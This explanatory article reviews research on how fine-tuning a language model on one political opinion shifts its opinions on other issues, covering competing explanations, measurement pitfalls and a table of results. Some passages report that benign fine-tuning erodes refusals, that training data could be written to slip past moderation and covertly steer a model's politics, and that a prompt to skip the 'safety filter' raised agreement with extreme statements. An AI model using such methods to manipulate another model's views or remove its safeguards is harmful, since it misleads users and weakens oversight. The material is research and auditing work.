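# How fine-tuning a language model on one political or moral opinion changes its other opinions

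## How a trained opinion can spread to other issues

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a small set of examples. Companies and researchers use it to give a model a specialty, a house style or a point of view. The examples usually cover one subject, but training on them can also change the model's answers on others. When the examples support one side of a contested political or moral question, the model's answers often change on political and moral questions the examples don't cover.

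Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about a thousand questions about immigration, each paired with a right-leaning answer, such as one favouring a border wall as a deterrent that upholds the rule of law. They removed any question that touched on their other topics, which included crime and guns. GPT-4 graded the answers and rated 33% of GPT-3.5's answers on crime and guns as right-leaning before the training and 76% afterwards. The same training had the opposite effect on Llama-2-7B, a smaller model from Meta, whose share of right-leaning answers on crime and guns fell from 46% to 27%. Both models are long out of date, but training on one topic also changed the opinions of the later GPT-4.1 on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*,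 fine-tuned it on 200 questions and answers about economics, and its answers changed on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model gets its general abilities from pretraining, which adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) step by step so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a very large body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that to predict how a speech by Barack Obama or an argument on a web forum continues, a model has to represent the speaker's goals, manner and views. A pretrained model can therefore write for either side of almost any dispute.

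Developers then turn the pretrained model into an assistant by training it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate responses and discouraging harmful ones. This includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Companies also do character training, which shapes the assistant's apparent values and beliefs. *Open Character Training* (2025) presents the first open implementation of it. The starting model, meaning the model just before the fine-tuning under study, therefore already has leanings. All four starting models that Chen and colleagues tested leaned left, to varying degrees.

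Most of the experiments on political opinions use supervised fine-tuning. The trainer supplies N pairs, each a question x and a desired answer y, and an optimiser adjusts the weights θ to make one quantity small:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. The sum covers only the training pairs, so if they are all about immigration, no term rewards or penalises any answer about guns. Many settings of the weights would reproduce the immigration answers about equally well but produce different answers about guns. The sum alone does not explain why training so often reaches a setting that changes the gun answers too.

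Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many practitioners use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 32, B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. This restricts how the model can change, but it does not confine the change to one subject, because the model uses the corrected matrix for every question.

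### What counts as a model's opinion

In this field, a model's opinion means a stable tendency in its answers, with no claim that the model believes anything. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to answer nine political questions with a number from 0 to 9. On eight of them, the model put over 95% of its probability on a single digit, such as 9 for support of gay marriage. When Terry asked it to justify such a rating, it typically began by saying that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions. Researchers still count the 9 as its opinion because the answer is repeatable and falls on one side of a dispute. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic consider it fraught to attribute beliefs or values to the language model itself, but sensible to attribute them to the assistant,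 a character whose responses the model generates.

The political opinions a model expresses depend partly on how it is asked. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-text answers from seven models. The two sets of scores correlated only moderately (r = 0.58) and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of matched cases. Answers also shift strongly, and in a consistent direction, when users state their own ideology. Chen and colleagues' prompt for collecting answers requested a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology", which leaves a model little room to decline to take sides. Comparing a model's opinions before and after training is therefore meaningful only if the way of asking stays the same.

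### Issues, bundles and axes

The target issue is the one on which the training data expresses an opinion. An off-target issue is one that the training data does not cover but that researchers test the model on afterwards. In Chen and colleagues' study, immigration was a target issue and guns were an off-target issue. Ideological spillover is a change in the model's answers on off-target issues caused by training on a target issue. Spillover is measured against the model before fine-tuning, so a model that already leaned right on guns and gives the same answers after training shows none.

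An opinion bundle is a set of opinions on separate issues that the same people, such as a party's supporters, tend to hold. In the United States, someone who favours a border wall is more likely than average to oppose gun licensing, although neither view implies the other. Spillover is interesting largely because training a model on one opinion in a bundle tends to shift it toward the others.

Researchers usually summarise the bundles with a left–right axis. A separate axis, from libertarian to authoritarian, measures how much control people think the state and tradition should have over personal conduct. The Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements, gives a score on each axis and defines left and right by economic views. Someone who wants low taxes and legal drugs is on the libertarian right, while someone who wants nationalised industry and strict censorship is on the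 authoritarian left. Chen and colleagues gave the questionnaire to their fine-tuned models. Whatever the training topic, leftward training had moved the models towards the libertarian left and rightward training towards the authoritarian right, so the two scores moved together even though they are defined independently.

Opinions on different issues can also move together without any political fine-tuning. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used a political questionnaire in 14 languages and found that larger models scored further towards the libertarian left. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can conflate distinct concepts. A score near the centre also does not always indicate moderate opinions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesises that near-centre scores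 in the smallest models often come from answers that barely depend on the statements' content.

Most of this research uses "left" and "right" in their American sense. Chen and colleagues built their questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and acknowledge that the labels mean different things elsewhere. Nourji (2026) says that earlier work on how models represent ideology centred on the US, and extends it to the European Parliament. The finding that training a model on immigration shifts its answers about guns also depends on American politics. In a country where guns do not divide the parties, it would be hard to describe that shift as a move to the left or right.

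### Three explanations of spillover

Three explanations are in play, and more than one of them could be true of the same model.

According to the persona explanation, training data is evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues ask, for each training pair, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" and predict that training on the pair makes the assistant more like that character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises the view as narrow data shifting the model towards the persona that best explains the data. For example, someone who defends a border wall is probably a conservative, and conservatives tend to oppose gun licensing, so training a model to defend the wall would also move its answers towards opposing gun licensing.

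This explanation predicts that the model's opinions on other issues will match those of a recognisable kind of person, even where that person disagrees with their party, and that its tone and taste will change too. Graham and colleagues saw something like this after training GPT-4.1 on answers with a snobbish appreciation of classical music. The model's answers leaned right on transgender people and left on the environment, a combination that fits a certain type of professor better than either party. The explanation also predicts less spread when the examples are no longer evidence of character. Marks and colleagues cite a result consistent with this for emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow training on insecure code. The behaviour does not appear when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code.

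The direction explanation holds that a model has an internal left–right scale that serves for many issues, and that training on one issue moves the model along this scale because that is an easy way to produce the required answers. The model doesn't have to imitate a particular kind of speaker. There is good evidence that such scales exist. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found that models represent liberal and conservative perspectives as positions along directions in their activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. One direction separated Republican from Democratic text with an AUC of 0.945 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Tam then pushed the activations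 along that direction while the model completed 150 sentences on contested subjects. Given "Medicare for All would", the model described a fairer way of providing healthcare after a leftward push and "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a rightward one.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning more directly than experiments that change activations by hand. For each of four models and six topics, they fine-tuned a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, then looked for neurons whose activity differed strongly between the two. About 4.35% of neurons differed regardless of topic, and another 0.65% differed only on particular topics. When they copied the activity of the general group from a right-leaning version into the original Llama-3.1-8B, its answers moved rightward across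 the topics. Copying the activity of a topic-specific group mainly shifted answers on that topic.

If training acts on a shared scale of this kind, opinions on other political issues should shift in the same direction as the opinion being trained, opposite training should produce opposite shifts, and opinions on non-political matters should not change. Tam's results suggest that a single scale is not a complete explanation. Removing the direction left a detectable lean on some prompts. One possible reason, according to Tam, is that partisanship occupies more than one dimension in the model.

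According to the safety-loss explanation, fine-tuning weakens the restraint on inflammatory answers that a model learned in assistant training, and its answers then drift towards extremes on any side. This weakening is well documented, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that even ordinary instruction data with nothing harmful in it can cause it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that refused nearly all harmful requests on 100 benign examples. The models then gave unsafe responses to as many as 85.7% of harmful requests, while their accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. LoRA reduced the early damage, but it helped less as the amount of training data grew. These findings concern refusals, and it remains a conjecture that the same weakening changes a model's political opinions.

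The conjecture makes the distinctive prediction that left-trained and right-trained models will be alike, more extreme or more scattered than the starting model but without a consistent tilt, and that politically neutral data will have the same effect. In an experiment whose results seem to fit this, Terry trained one copy of the Qwen model to name sports teams from coastal states as its favourites and another to name Southern teams, expecting a liberal model and a conservative one. The two models instead gave similar, scattered ratings, and both became more supportive of the Second Amendment and of abortion. Terry suggests the simpler explanation that the models may just have learned to express opinions, since the starting model disclaims them and the training answers state preferences outright. Some of the scatter may also be incoherence, because the fine-tuned models often could not give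 a sensible reason for their ratings.

Training the same model in opposite directions on the same issue is probably the easiest way to test safety loss against the other two accounts. Graham and colleagues answered the same 200 economics questions once from the right and once from the left, and trained the model on each set separately. Most off-target answers moved right after the first training and left after the second, which safety loss alone cannot explain. However, their test for extreme content shows a possible sign of safety loss. On prompts that probed hard-left views, the right-trained model's extremity score rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the left-trained model's 0.37. A persona or a direction may determine which way a model moves, while weakened safety training affects how far it moves.

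The persona and direction explanations are harder to tell apart, because a model could implement a partisan persona using such a direction. Their predictions differ only for traits outside politics and for issues on which a familiar type of person disagrees with the party.

### Who needs to know

People who adapt a model to a company's data are the most likely to cause spillover without noticing. Graham and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 50 answers giving workplace advice shifted a model's opinions to the left, while fine-tuning on 62 answers about business and finance shifted them to the right. Capability tests did not reveal the problem, since all but one of their fine-tuned models scored within one percentage point of the starting model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

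Spillover is hard for auditors to identify because they often see a model's answers but not its training data. An audit that covers only the target issue will miss spillover, and an auditor without access to the starting model cannot tell spillover from a lean the model already had. Auditors also cannot assume that spillover is accidental. Graham and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately write examples that pass a provider's moderation and still steer the model's politics.

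Developers who want a model to take a chosen political position, or to stay neutral, can choose a remedy based on what causes the spillover. If it comes from a persona, they can change what the training examples imply about the speaker. If it comes from a shared direction, they can try to keep that part of the model fixed during training. Zhang and colleagues did this by freezing the general neurons, which cut the spillover by 20% on average. If it comes from weakened safety training, they can add safety examples. A few were enough to restore refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

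## Measuring a model's political position before and after training

Researchers measure spillover by giving the starting model and the fine-tuned model the same test. The comparison can mislead because fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to a test, for example by making it pick a side where it previously would not.

### The lean score

Chen and colleagues reduced each model's answers on a topic to one number. GPT-4 labelled every answer left, neutral or right, and the labels counted as −1, 0 and +1. The average of these values is the lean score, which works out as:

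lean score = share of right-leaning answers − share of left-leaning answers

The lean score runs from −1, when every answer leans left, to +1, when every answer leans right. The shift is the score after fine-tuning minus the starting model's score. It can range from −2 to +2, and a positive shift means the model moved right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about guns, and 60 answers lean left, 30 are neutral and 10 lean right. Its lean score is 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.5. After fine-tuning on immigration, it gives 20 left-leaning, 30 neutral and 50 right-leaning answers to the same questions, for a score of 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.3. The model has shifted right by 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8.

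Very different sets of answers can produce the same score. If 40 of the left-leaning answers had become neutral and the number of right-leaning answers had stayed the same, the shift would have been 0.4 rightward. A score near zero can come from an even split between left and right as well as from mostly neutral answers. Before any training, Llama-2-7B scored −0.02 on immigration in Chen and colleagues' test, with 50% of its answers left-leaning, 48% right-leaning and 2% neutral. Papers should publish these three percentages along with the score.

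Papers also differ on which sign means left. Negative numbers mean left in Chen and colleagues' work and on the economic axis of the Political Compass. But *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), a role-play test of political values, puts the left at +100 and the right at −100.

### Open answers and an LLM judge

The method closest to ordinary use is to have the model write freely and a second language model, the LLM judge, grade the text. This can capture hedging, tone and the choice of arguments, which a multiple-choice test misses, but its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the judge.

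Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of three human annotators. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was between 0.70 and 0.73. GPT-4 matched the human labels least well on neutral answers. It scored 0.42 on these, compared with 0.92 on left-leaning answers and 0.85 on right-leaning ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels.

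GPT-4 also applied the neutral label more often to right-leaning answers than to left-leaning ones. It had written both sets of training answers before grading them. On science, it labelled 64% of the right-leaning answers neutral, compared with 29% of the left-leaning ones. On gender and sexuality, the figures were 49% and 2%. A fine-tuned model that reproduced the right-leaning science answers would therefore score only +0.34, while one that reproduced the left-leaning answers would score −0.71. GPT-4 may have been a biased grader, or it may have written milder answers for the right. Either way, reproducing the right-leaning answers gives a score closer to zero, so researchers should test a grader on the training answers before comparing shifts in opposite directions.

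### Forced choice

In a forced-choice test, the model gets a statement and a fixed set of options, and a program searches the reply for the letter or label of one option. The test takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and doesn't need a judge, whose bias could distort the results. However, it doesn't measure the model's tone or reasons, and it often has no neutral option.

Models often decline to choose an answer to political test questions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gave ten models the Political Compass statements and answer options without ordering them to pick one. Even the most compliant model gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the statements, and three of the four GPT models never gave one. In 95% of the unusable replies the researchers examined, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion. Most earlier studies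 had dealt with this by adding an instruction to choose. Röttger and colleagues tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die, but the GPT-4 models still gave almost no usable answers. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped once the prompt contained threats.

These models are obsolete, but declined answers can still distort before-and-after comparisons. Suppose the starting model declines 30 out of 100 questions and the fine-tuned model answers them all. The two sets of usable answers then cover different questions, and part of the apparent shift may come from the 30 that the first model skipped. Studies should report the rate of declined answers for each model.

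Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can read how much probability it gives to each option's letter and rescale those numbers to add up to 1. This captures degrees of agreement and removes the randomness of sampling. But rescaling hides the letters' total probability, which may be very low if the model was fine-tuned to answer in paragraphs. The rescaled numbers would then look the same as if it had answered with a letter.

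### Survey questions with human answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew surveys. Each question comes with the answers of a large sample of Americans, both overall and for 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

Santurkar and colleagues compared a model's answers with a group's by measuring how much probability would have to move, and how many steps along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. If W is this distance (the 1-Wasserstein distance) and N is the number of options, the match on a question is 1 − W/(N − 1). For example, suppose a question has four options from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and everyone in the group answers "A great deal". If the model puts all its probability on the next option, the match is 1 − 1/3,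 or about 0.67. If it puts all its probability on "Not at all", the match is 0. They left refusals out of this calculation and compared them separately.

A lean score can show that a model's answers moved right, but only a comparison with the human answers can show whether they moved towards those of Republicans or towards positions that few Americans hold. However, the scores for different groups are close. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which the researchers describe as generally liberal, had a match of 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people. A real switch from one side to the other could therefore change the scores by only a few hundredths. The test also covers only American opinion, in English, at the time of the surveys.

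### The Political Compass

The Political Compass converts answers to its 62 statements into two coordinates between −10 and +10, using an unpublished formula. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the September 2026 study of small and mid-sized open models, reconstructed the formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. In this reconstruction, 18 statements affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one and one affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for each economic statement, and the social coordinate by an average of 0.47 points for each social statement. A model that always picks the first option, "Strongly disagree", scores 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, so it looks distinctly authoritarian even though its answers don't depend on what the statements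 say.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that the test misses much of what open answers would show, but defends it as a consistent way to compare many models. It cites Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) as evidence that different questionnaires agree on which way a model leans. That study gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. Most tests placed most models left of centre, but the Nolan Test classified most of the same models as centrists, so a model's measured position depended partly on the questionnaire.

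An arbitrary centre matters less when the same test is given before and after training. The coordinates also mix issues, which is a bigger problem for spillover research. Fourteen of the 62 statements are about the economy, so fine-tuning on economics could move the economic coordinate without any spillover. To measure spillover, researchers have to leave out the statements on the target issue and score the rest.

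### How a score can move without a change of opinion

Rewording a question can shift a model's measured position by more than the differences researchers want to measure. When Röttger and colleagues asked Mistral 7B how it "perceives" the Political Compass statements, instead of asking for its "perspective", its position moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). The largest gaps between paraphrases exceeded the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website's 2020 chart. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed when they wrote something like a blog post, and there were no changes from disagreement to agreement. The researchers recommended testing models in ways that match actual use, checking robustness extensively, and limiting claims to the setting tested.

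*Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026) examined the same problem in newer models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3. It sampled 300 configurations for each condition, varying the language, instructions, answer format, order of the options and other features of the prompt. Changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. To avoid mistaking a preference for one letter or position for an opinion, the study also reversed the options, the letters, or both, and averaged the results over the four arrangements.

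That study found that always taking a model's most probable answer makes repeated runs identical but makes the answers depend more on small changes in the prompt, so the apparent stability is misleading. It also found that letting a model reason before it answers can change the result. Qwen 3 models scored 0.33 points further left on the economic axis, on average, in thinking mode than in non-thinking mode, although the two modes also used different sampling settings. Researchers should therefore use the same mode before and after training.

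Some prompts push the model towards an answer. One of the study's prompts told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, this raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by 1.32 points on a 0-to-3 scale, and agreement with a statement about astrology by 1.20. The astrology increase suggests that the models were agreeing with whatever they were shown, which has little to do with politics.

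Chen and colleagues' prompt asked for "a distinct political ideology". It listed neutral as an option, but only 0.1% of Llama-2-7B's answers on the economy were neutral before training. Their results therefore show which way a model leans when the prompt encourages it to take a side. Training may change its answers to ordinary questions less.

### When the judge is the problem

An LLM judge can have its own political lean. To check for this, Khetan and Khetan gave three judges, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and a balanced one. On a scale where +100 is far left, the average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5. The judges could tell the answers apart, but they scored the balanced one as left-leaning, with little difference between judges. Many studies use several judges and report that they agree, but this agreement would not reveal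 a lean that the judges share.

The judge may also respond to partisan style. Chen and colleagues considered the objection that their fine-tuned models had only learned phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan on any topic. Their Political Compass results count against this, since the models shifted in the same direction as before, whether the questionnaire's own formula or Claude 3 Sonnet scored the answers. The size of the shift, however, could differ greatly. After right-leaning training on race, Llama-2-7B moved right by an average of 0.59 across the other five topics in the original test, but by only 0.03 on the Political Compass statements with Claude as the judge. GPT-3.5 moved by 0.86 on these statements after the same training, so the new test could detect large shifts. Both the questions and the judge had changed, so it is unclear which of them explains Llama's smaller shift.

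Style can even be part of the scoring rule. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan) adds up ten traits, counting "moral certainty" as conservative and "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal. Based on the published trait scores and weights, these two traits account for about a third of the gap between Claude's and Grok's scores. Fine-tuning that made a model blunter would move its score to the right even if the model still supported the same policies.

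A model can also change its tone while its opinions stay almost the same. When *Navigating the digital spectrum* prompted the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, the share of "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" answers on economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. A judge that labels mild answers as neutral would probably have reported a much larger move to the centre.

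### Where models start in 2026

The best recent evidence suggests that most models are moderately left of centre before further training, but how far left is uncertain. Khetan and Khetan put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a minimum wage, with growing pressure to take a position. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, and newer but small ones such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Seven of the eight scored between 19 and 39 points to the left, but a balanced answer also scored 15.5 points to the left, so much of this apparent lean may come from the judges' own bias. For the eighth model, Grok 4.1, the paper reports three different scores, from 7.8 to 22.7 points to the right, and the smallest is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

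A model that leans left overall can still give conservative answers on single issues. In a scenario about teaching gender theory in elementary schools, seven of the eight models were opposed and the other was mixed to opposed.

The larger models in *Navigating the digital spectrum* were on the libertarian left when not instructed to play a role. The study covered only models from 2025, so its results may not hold for those released since. Even the largest Gemma and Qwen models gave left-leaning answers to only about 70% of the economic statements, compared with the 50% expected from random answering. Researchers should measure the starting model themselves instead of assuming a figure from the literature, especially because a model that starts on the left has more room to move right, which distorts comparisons between leftward and rightward training.

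### Controls for a spillover test

A spillover test needs some questions that have no political side, such as how to convert miles to kilometres or how to store bread. If the lean score changes on these too, the judge is probably reacting to tone. Graham and colleagues included a null control in their experiments on food advice. Questions about music or art are less suitable because a change in taste may be real spillover.

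The researchers should also fine-tune a copy of the model on a balanced set, with the same questions and style but equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning answers. Any shift in this copy comes from fine-tuning on such material, regardless of which side the answers take. General-purpose data is a weaker substitute. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions they used as neutral data, the model's answers moved left. They suspect that Alpaca contains some political content. If fine-tuning itself moves a model left, a researcher without a balanced control would overestimate the effect of left-leaning examples and underestimate the effect of right-leaning ones.

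Repeated samples show how much of a shift could be chance. A single answer's variance is the combined share of left-leaning and right-leaning answers minus the square of the lean score. In the invented example above, that is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 before training and 0.70 − 0.09 = 0.61 after it. With 100 independent answers each time, the standard error of the shift is √((0.45 + 0.61)/100), or about 0.10. A shift of 0.8 is far larger than that, but a shift of 0.15 could easily be noise. The samples should also vary the question's wording, which is the largest source of instability. In few-shot prompting, which shows the model a few example answers in its prompt without changing its weights, the examples should vary too. When Graham and colleagues compared this method with fine-tuning, they drew five examples at random, repeated the draw five times and averaged the results.

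This standard error describes one fine-tuned model. It doesn't measure how much the result would vary if someone trained the model again on the same data in a different random order. Measuring that requires several training runs, and researchers should report the spread between runs alongside the average shift.

Finally, a general capability check helps rule out the possibility that training damaged the model. If a model with a lean score of −0.5 can no longer follow the questions and answers at random, its score will move to around zero, which looks like a shift of 0.5 to the right. School mathematics problems, which Graham and colleagues used, will detect severe damage. They may miss a model that still calculates well but gives incoherent political answers, so it also helps to check whether its answers to related questions are consistent. *Navigating the digital spectrum* did this for the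 smallest Gemma model, whose coordinates were close to the centre, and found that its answers leaned left and right equally often, as random answers would.

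## Testing whether training on one issue moves the others

The results on immigration and guns at the start come from a larger experiment that Chen and colleagues published in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, each time on one political topic and in one direction, and tested every fine-tuned model on six topics. Both models are now outdated, but later studies have reused the data, including Zhang and colleagues' work on political neurons. The full results are also more uneven than the usual summary suggests.

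### Building the dataset

The dataset, IdeoINST, has about 6,000 questions and requests for an opinion, roughly 1,000 on each of six topics: crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. Each one has a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer.

Chen and colleagues started with the Pew survey questions in OpinionQA and chose a set for each topic, ranging from 37 questions on immigration to 165 on gender and sexuality. They repeatedly showed GPT-4 five questions drawn at random from the pool and asked it for 20 new ones, until each topic had at least 1,000. A program discarded any new question that was worded too much like an existing one. This filter removes near-copies but not paraphrases, so the 1,042 immigration questions, grown from 37 originals, may cover far fewer distinct disputes.

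GPT-4 also wrote the answers. Its instructions were to stay under 100 words and to "subtly convey the principles and values" of one side without naming it. One question is whether buying any firearm should require a licence. The left-leaning answer supports this as a sensible safety measure, while the right-leaning one cites the Second Amendment and recommends enforcing existing laws instead.

Many questions belong to more than one topic, which could spoil the experiment. If the immigration data included a question about immigrants and crime, a later change in the model's answers on crime would be unsurprising. Before training a model on a topic, the researchers therefore used GPT-3.5 to check whether each question was related to any of the other five topics. They removed overlapping questions from the training data but kept them in the tests.

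### Reading the grid of shifts

Six topics and two directions give 12 fine-tuned versions of each model, each tested on all six topics. The table shows the shifts for the six versions of each model trained on right-leaning data. Rows are training topics and columns are test topics. Each cell gives the shift for Llama-2-7B first and GPT-3.5 second, and positive numbers mean a rightward shift.

| Trained on | Crime and guns | Economy | Gender | Immigration | Race | Science |
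|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | 0.92 / 1.03 | 0.93 / 1.58 | 0.44 / 1.18 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 1.46 | 0.01 / 1.02 |
| Economy | 0.54 / 0.94 | 1.54 / 1.72 | 0.86 / 1.29 | 0.22 / 1.07 | 1.22 / 1.52 | 0.27 / 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.23 / 0.93 | 1.25 / 1.53 | 1.12 / 1.34 | 0.24 / 1.09 | 1.16 / 1.45 | 0.09 / 0.82 |
| Immigration | −0.20 / 0.75 | 0.48 / 1.40 | 0.70 / 1.24 | 0.90 / 1.16 | 0.64 / 1.35 | −0.06 / 0.68 |
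| Race | 0.45 / 0.94 | 1.34 / 1.62 | 0.90 / 1.30 | 0.11 / 1.07 | 1.34 / 1.51 | 0.16 / 0.86 |
| Science | 0.46 / 0.99 | 1.15 / 1.61 | 0.79 / 1.32 | 0.14 / 1.07 | 0.98 / 1.46 | 0.34 / 0.94 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows the shifts on the target issue, and every other cell shows spillover. For example, GPT-3.5 trained on race started with a lean score of −0.78 on the economy and shifted by 1.62, finishing at +0.84, strongly on the right. A large shift doesn't always move a model across the centre, though. Llama-2-7B trained on immigration moved 0.48 to the right on the economy, but it had started at −0.66, so its answers still leaned left on balance.

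For GPT-3.5, the choice of training topic hardly mattered. Its opinions shifted by an average of 1.28 on the topic it was trained on and 1.18 on the other topics. Training on right-leaning answers about crime moved its opinions on science slightly further than training on right-leaning answers about science did. The model trained on race had seen none of IdeoINST's right-leaning science answers, but it scored +0.34 on science, the same score GPT-4 gave those answers.

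Training Llama-2-7B on one issue shifted its views on other issues by 0.54 on average, compared with 1.03 on the target issue, and this spillover varied much more. Most of it was on the economy, gender and race, where the model had started well to the left. Right-leaning training on other topics often had little effect on its views on crime, immigration and science, where it had started close to zero.

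The only substantial reversal is the −0.20 shift on crime and guns after training on immigration. With about 1,000 test questions, the standard error of this shift is about 0.04, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it, though a second training run might have given a different result. Neutral answers rose from 2% to 21% and right-leaning answers fell by almost the same amount, while left-leaning answers stayed at 52%, so the model did not become more left-wing in any ordinary sense.

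Left-leaning training moved both models leftward on every topic. The shifts were mostly smaller than the rightward ones, partly because the models started on the left. GPT-3.5 scored −0.85 on gender before fine-tuning, so it could move at most 0.15 further left.

Across both directions and both models, 117 of the 120 off-target shifts were in the direction of the training data. The published version of the paper adds Mistral-7B and Alpaca-7B and reports similar results. Comparisons with the diagonal need some caution because the researchers describe no held-out questions for the target issue, so the diagonal scores probably come largely from questions the model had already seen with their answers.

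### Could the models have learned only partisan phrasing?

The Political Compass check, which used Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, addresses the objection that the models had only learned phrases GPT-4 labels as partisan. Chen and colleagues chose Claude over Llama-2-70B because it agreed less with GPT-4 (a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.82 for Llama).

When Claude graded the answers, all 24 fine-tuned models had moved in the trained direction. Right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89, which is strong evidence against the objection for that model. Left-leaning training moved both models by roughly 0.35 to 0.71. Right-leaning training had a much weaker effect on Llama-2-7B. Five of its six shifts were no larger than 0.16, the equivalent of five of the 62 answers switching from left to right, and the smallest was equivalent to a single switch. Changes that small could be due to chance,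 so partisan phrasing could still explain some of Llama's large rightward shifts in the original test.

### How unrelated the topics are

Chen and colleagues conclude that models carry an ideology from one topic to other, "unrelated" topics. The experiment doesn't fully support calling the topics unrelated, because they share questions, arguments and values.

Some overlap between issues comes from the test questions themselves. One question in the race set asks about affirmative action in education and employment, and another asks whether prejudice is entrenched in employers' decisions. Both are also about the economy. The filter should keep them out of the training data for race, but a model trained on the economy still has to answer them in the race test. If it has learned to oppose government intervention in the labour market, it could easily oppose affirmative action in hiring too, and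 the grid counts that as spillover.

The filter also checked only the questions, but an answer can express an opinion on a topic the question doesn't raise. In the science set, the right-leaning answer to a question about global warming warns against harming businesses and jobs, and favors market-based solutions over government regulation. Training on such answers teaches a model opinions about economics as well as science. Likewise, the right-leaning answers on immigration and guns both appeal to upholding or enforcing the law.

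If overlap explained most of the spillover, closely related topics would affect each other most. Llama-2-7B's results partly fit this prediction. Among the off-target topics, training on race moved its economic answers most (1.34), and training on the economy moved its answers about race most (1.22). But GPT-3.5's economic answers moved by 1.62 after training on race and by 1.61 after training on science, even though science has much less to do with inequality than race does. Shared questions can't explain that pattern, though shared arguments might explain part of it.

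The results still support a narrower finding, that training on one political topic changed answers on topics the researchers had categorized separately, including answers to questions with no counterpart in the training data. It is harder to tell whether training also changes opinions that are related only because the same people tend to hold them, which is the question that matters for opinion bundles. Someone with the dataset could get closer to an answer with little extra work by scoring the overlapping test questions separately from the rest, since the filter has already labelled them.

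Graham and colleagues provide better evidence that the effect extends to other subjects, since fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on their economics data also changed its answers on cultural taste. The effect also appeared in Gemma-3 and in evaluations without an LLM judge, so it does not depend on the older models or the grader that Chen and colleagues used.

### Distance from the training data

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes tests of models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative multi-turn conversations. The tests covered direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a task that measures gender bias. According to the abstract, the ideological shifts became smaller as the tests moved further in meaning from the training conversations, but the training still affected behaviour on the gender-bias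 task.

This seems to conflict with GPT-3.5's nearly uniform grid. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues' topics are all familiar disputes between the American parties, so none is far removed from the others. The ICML study covers a wider range, from explicit political questions to a task that doesn't ask for an opinion.

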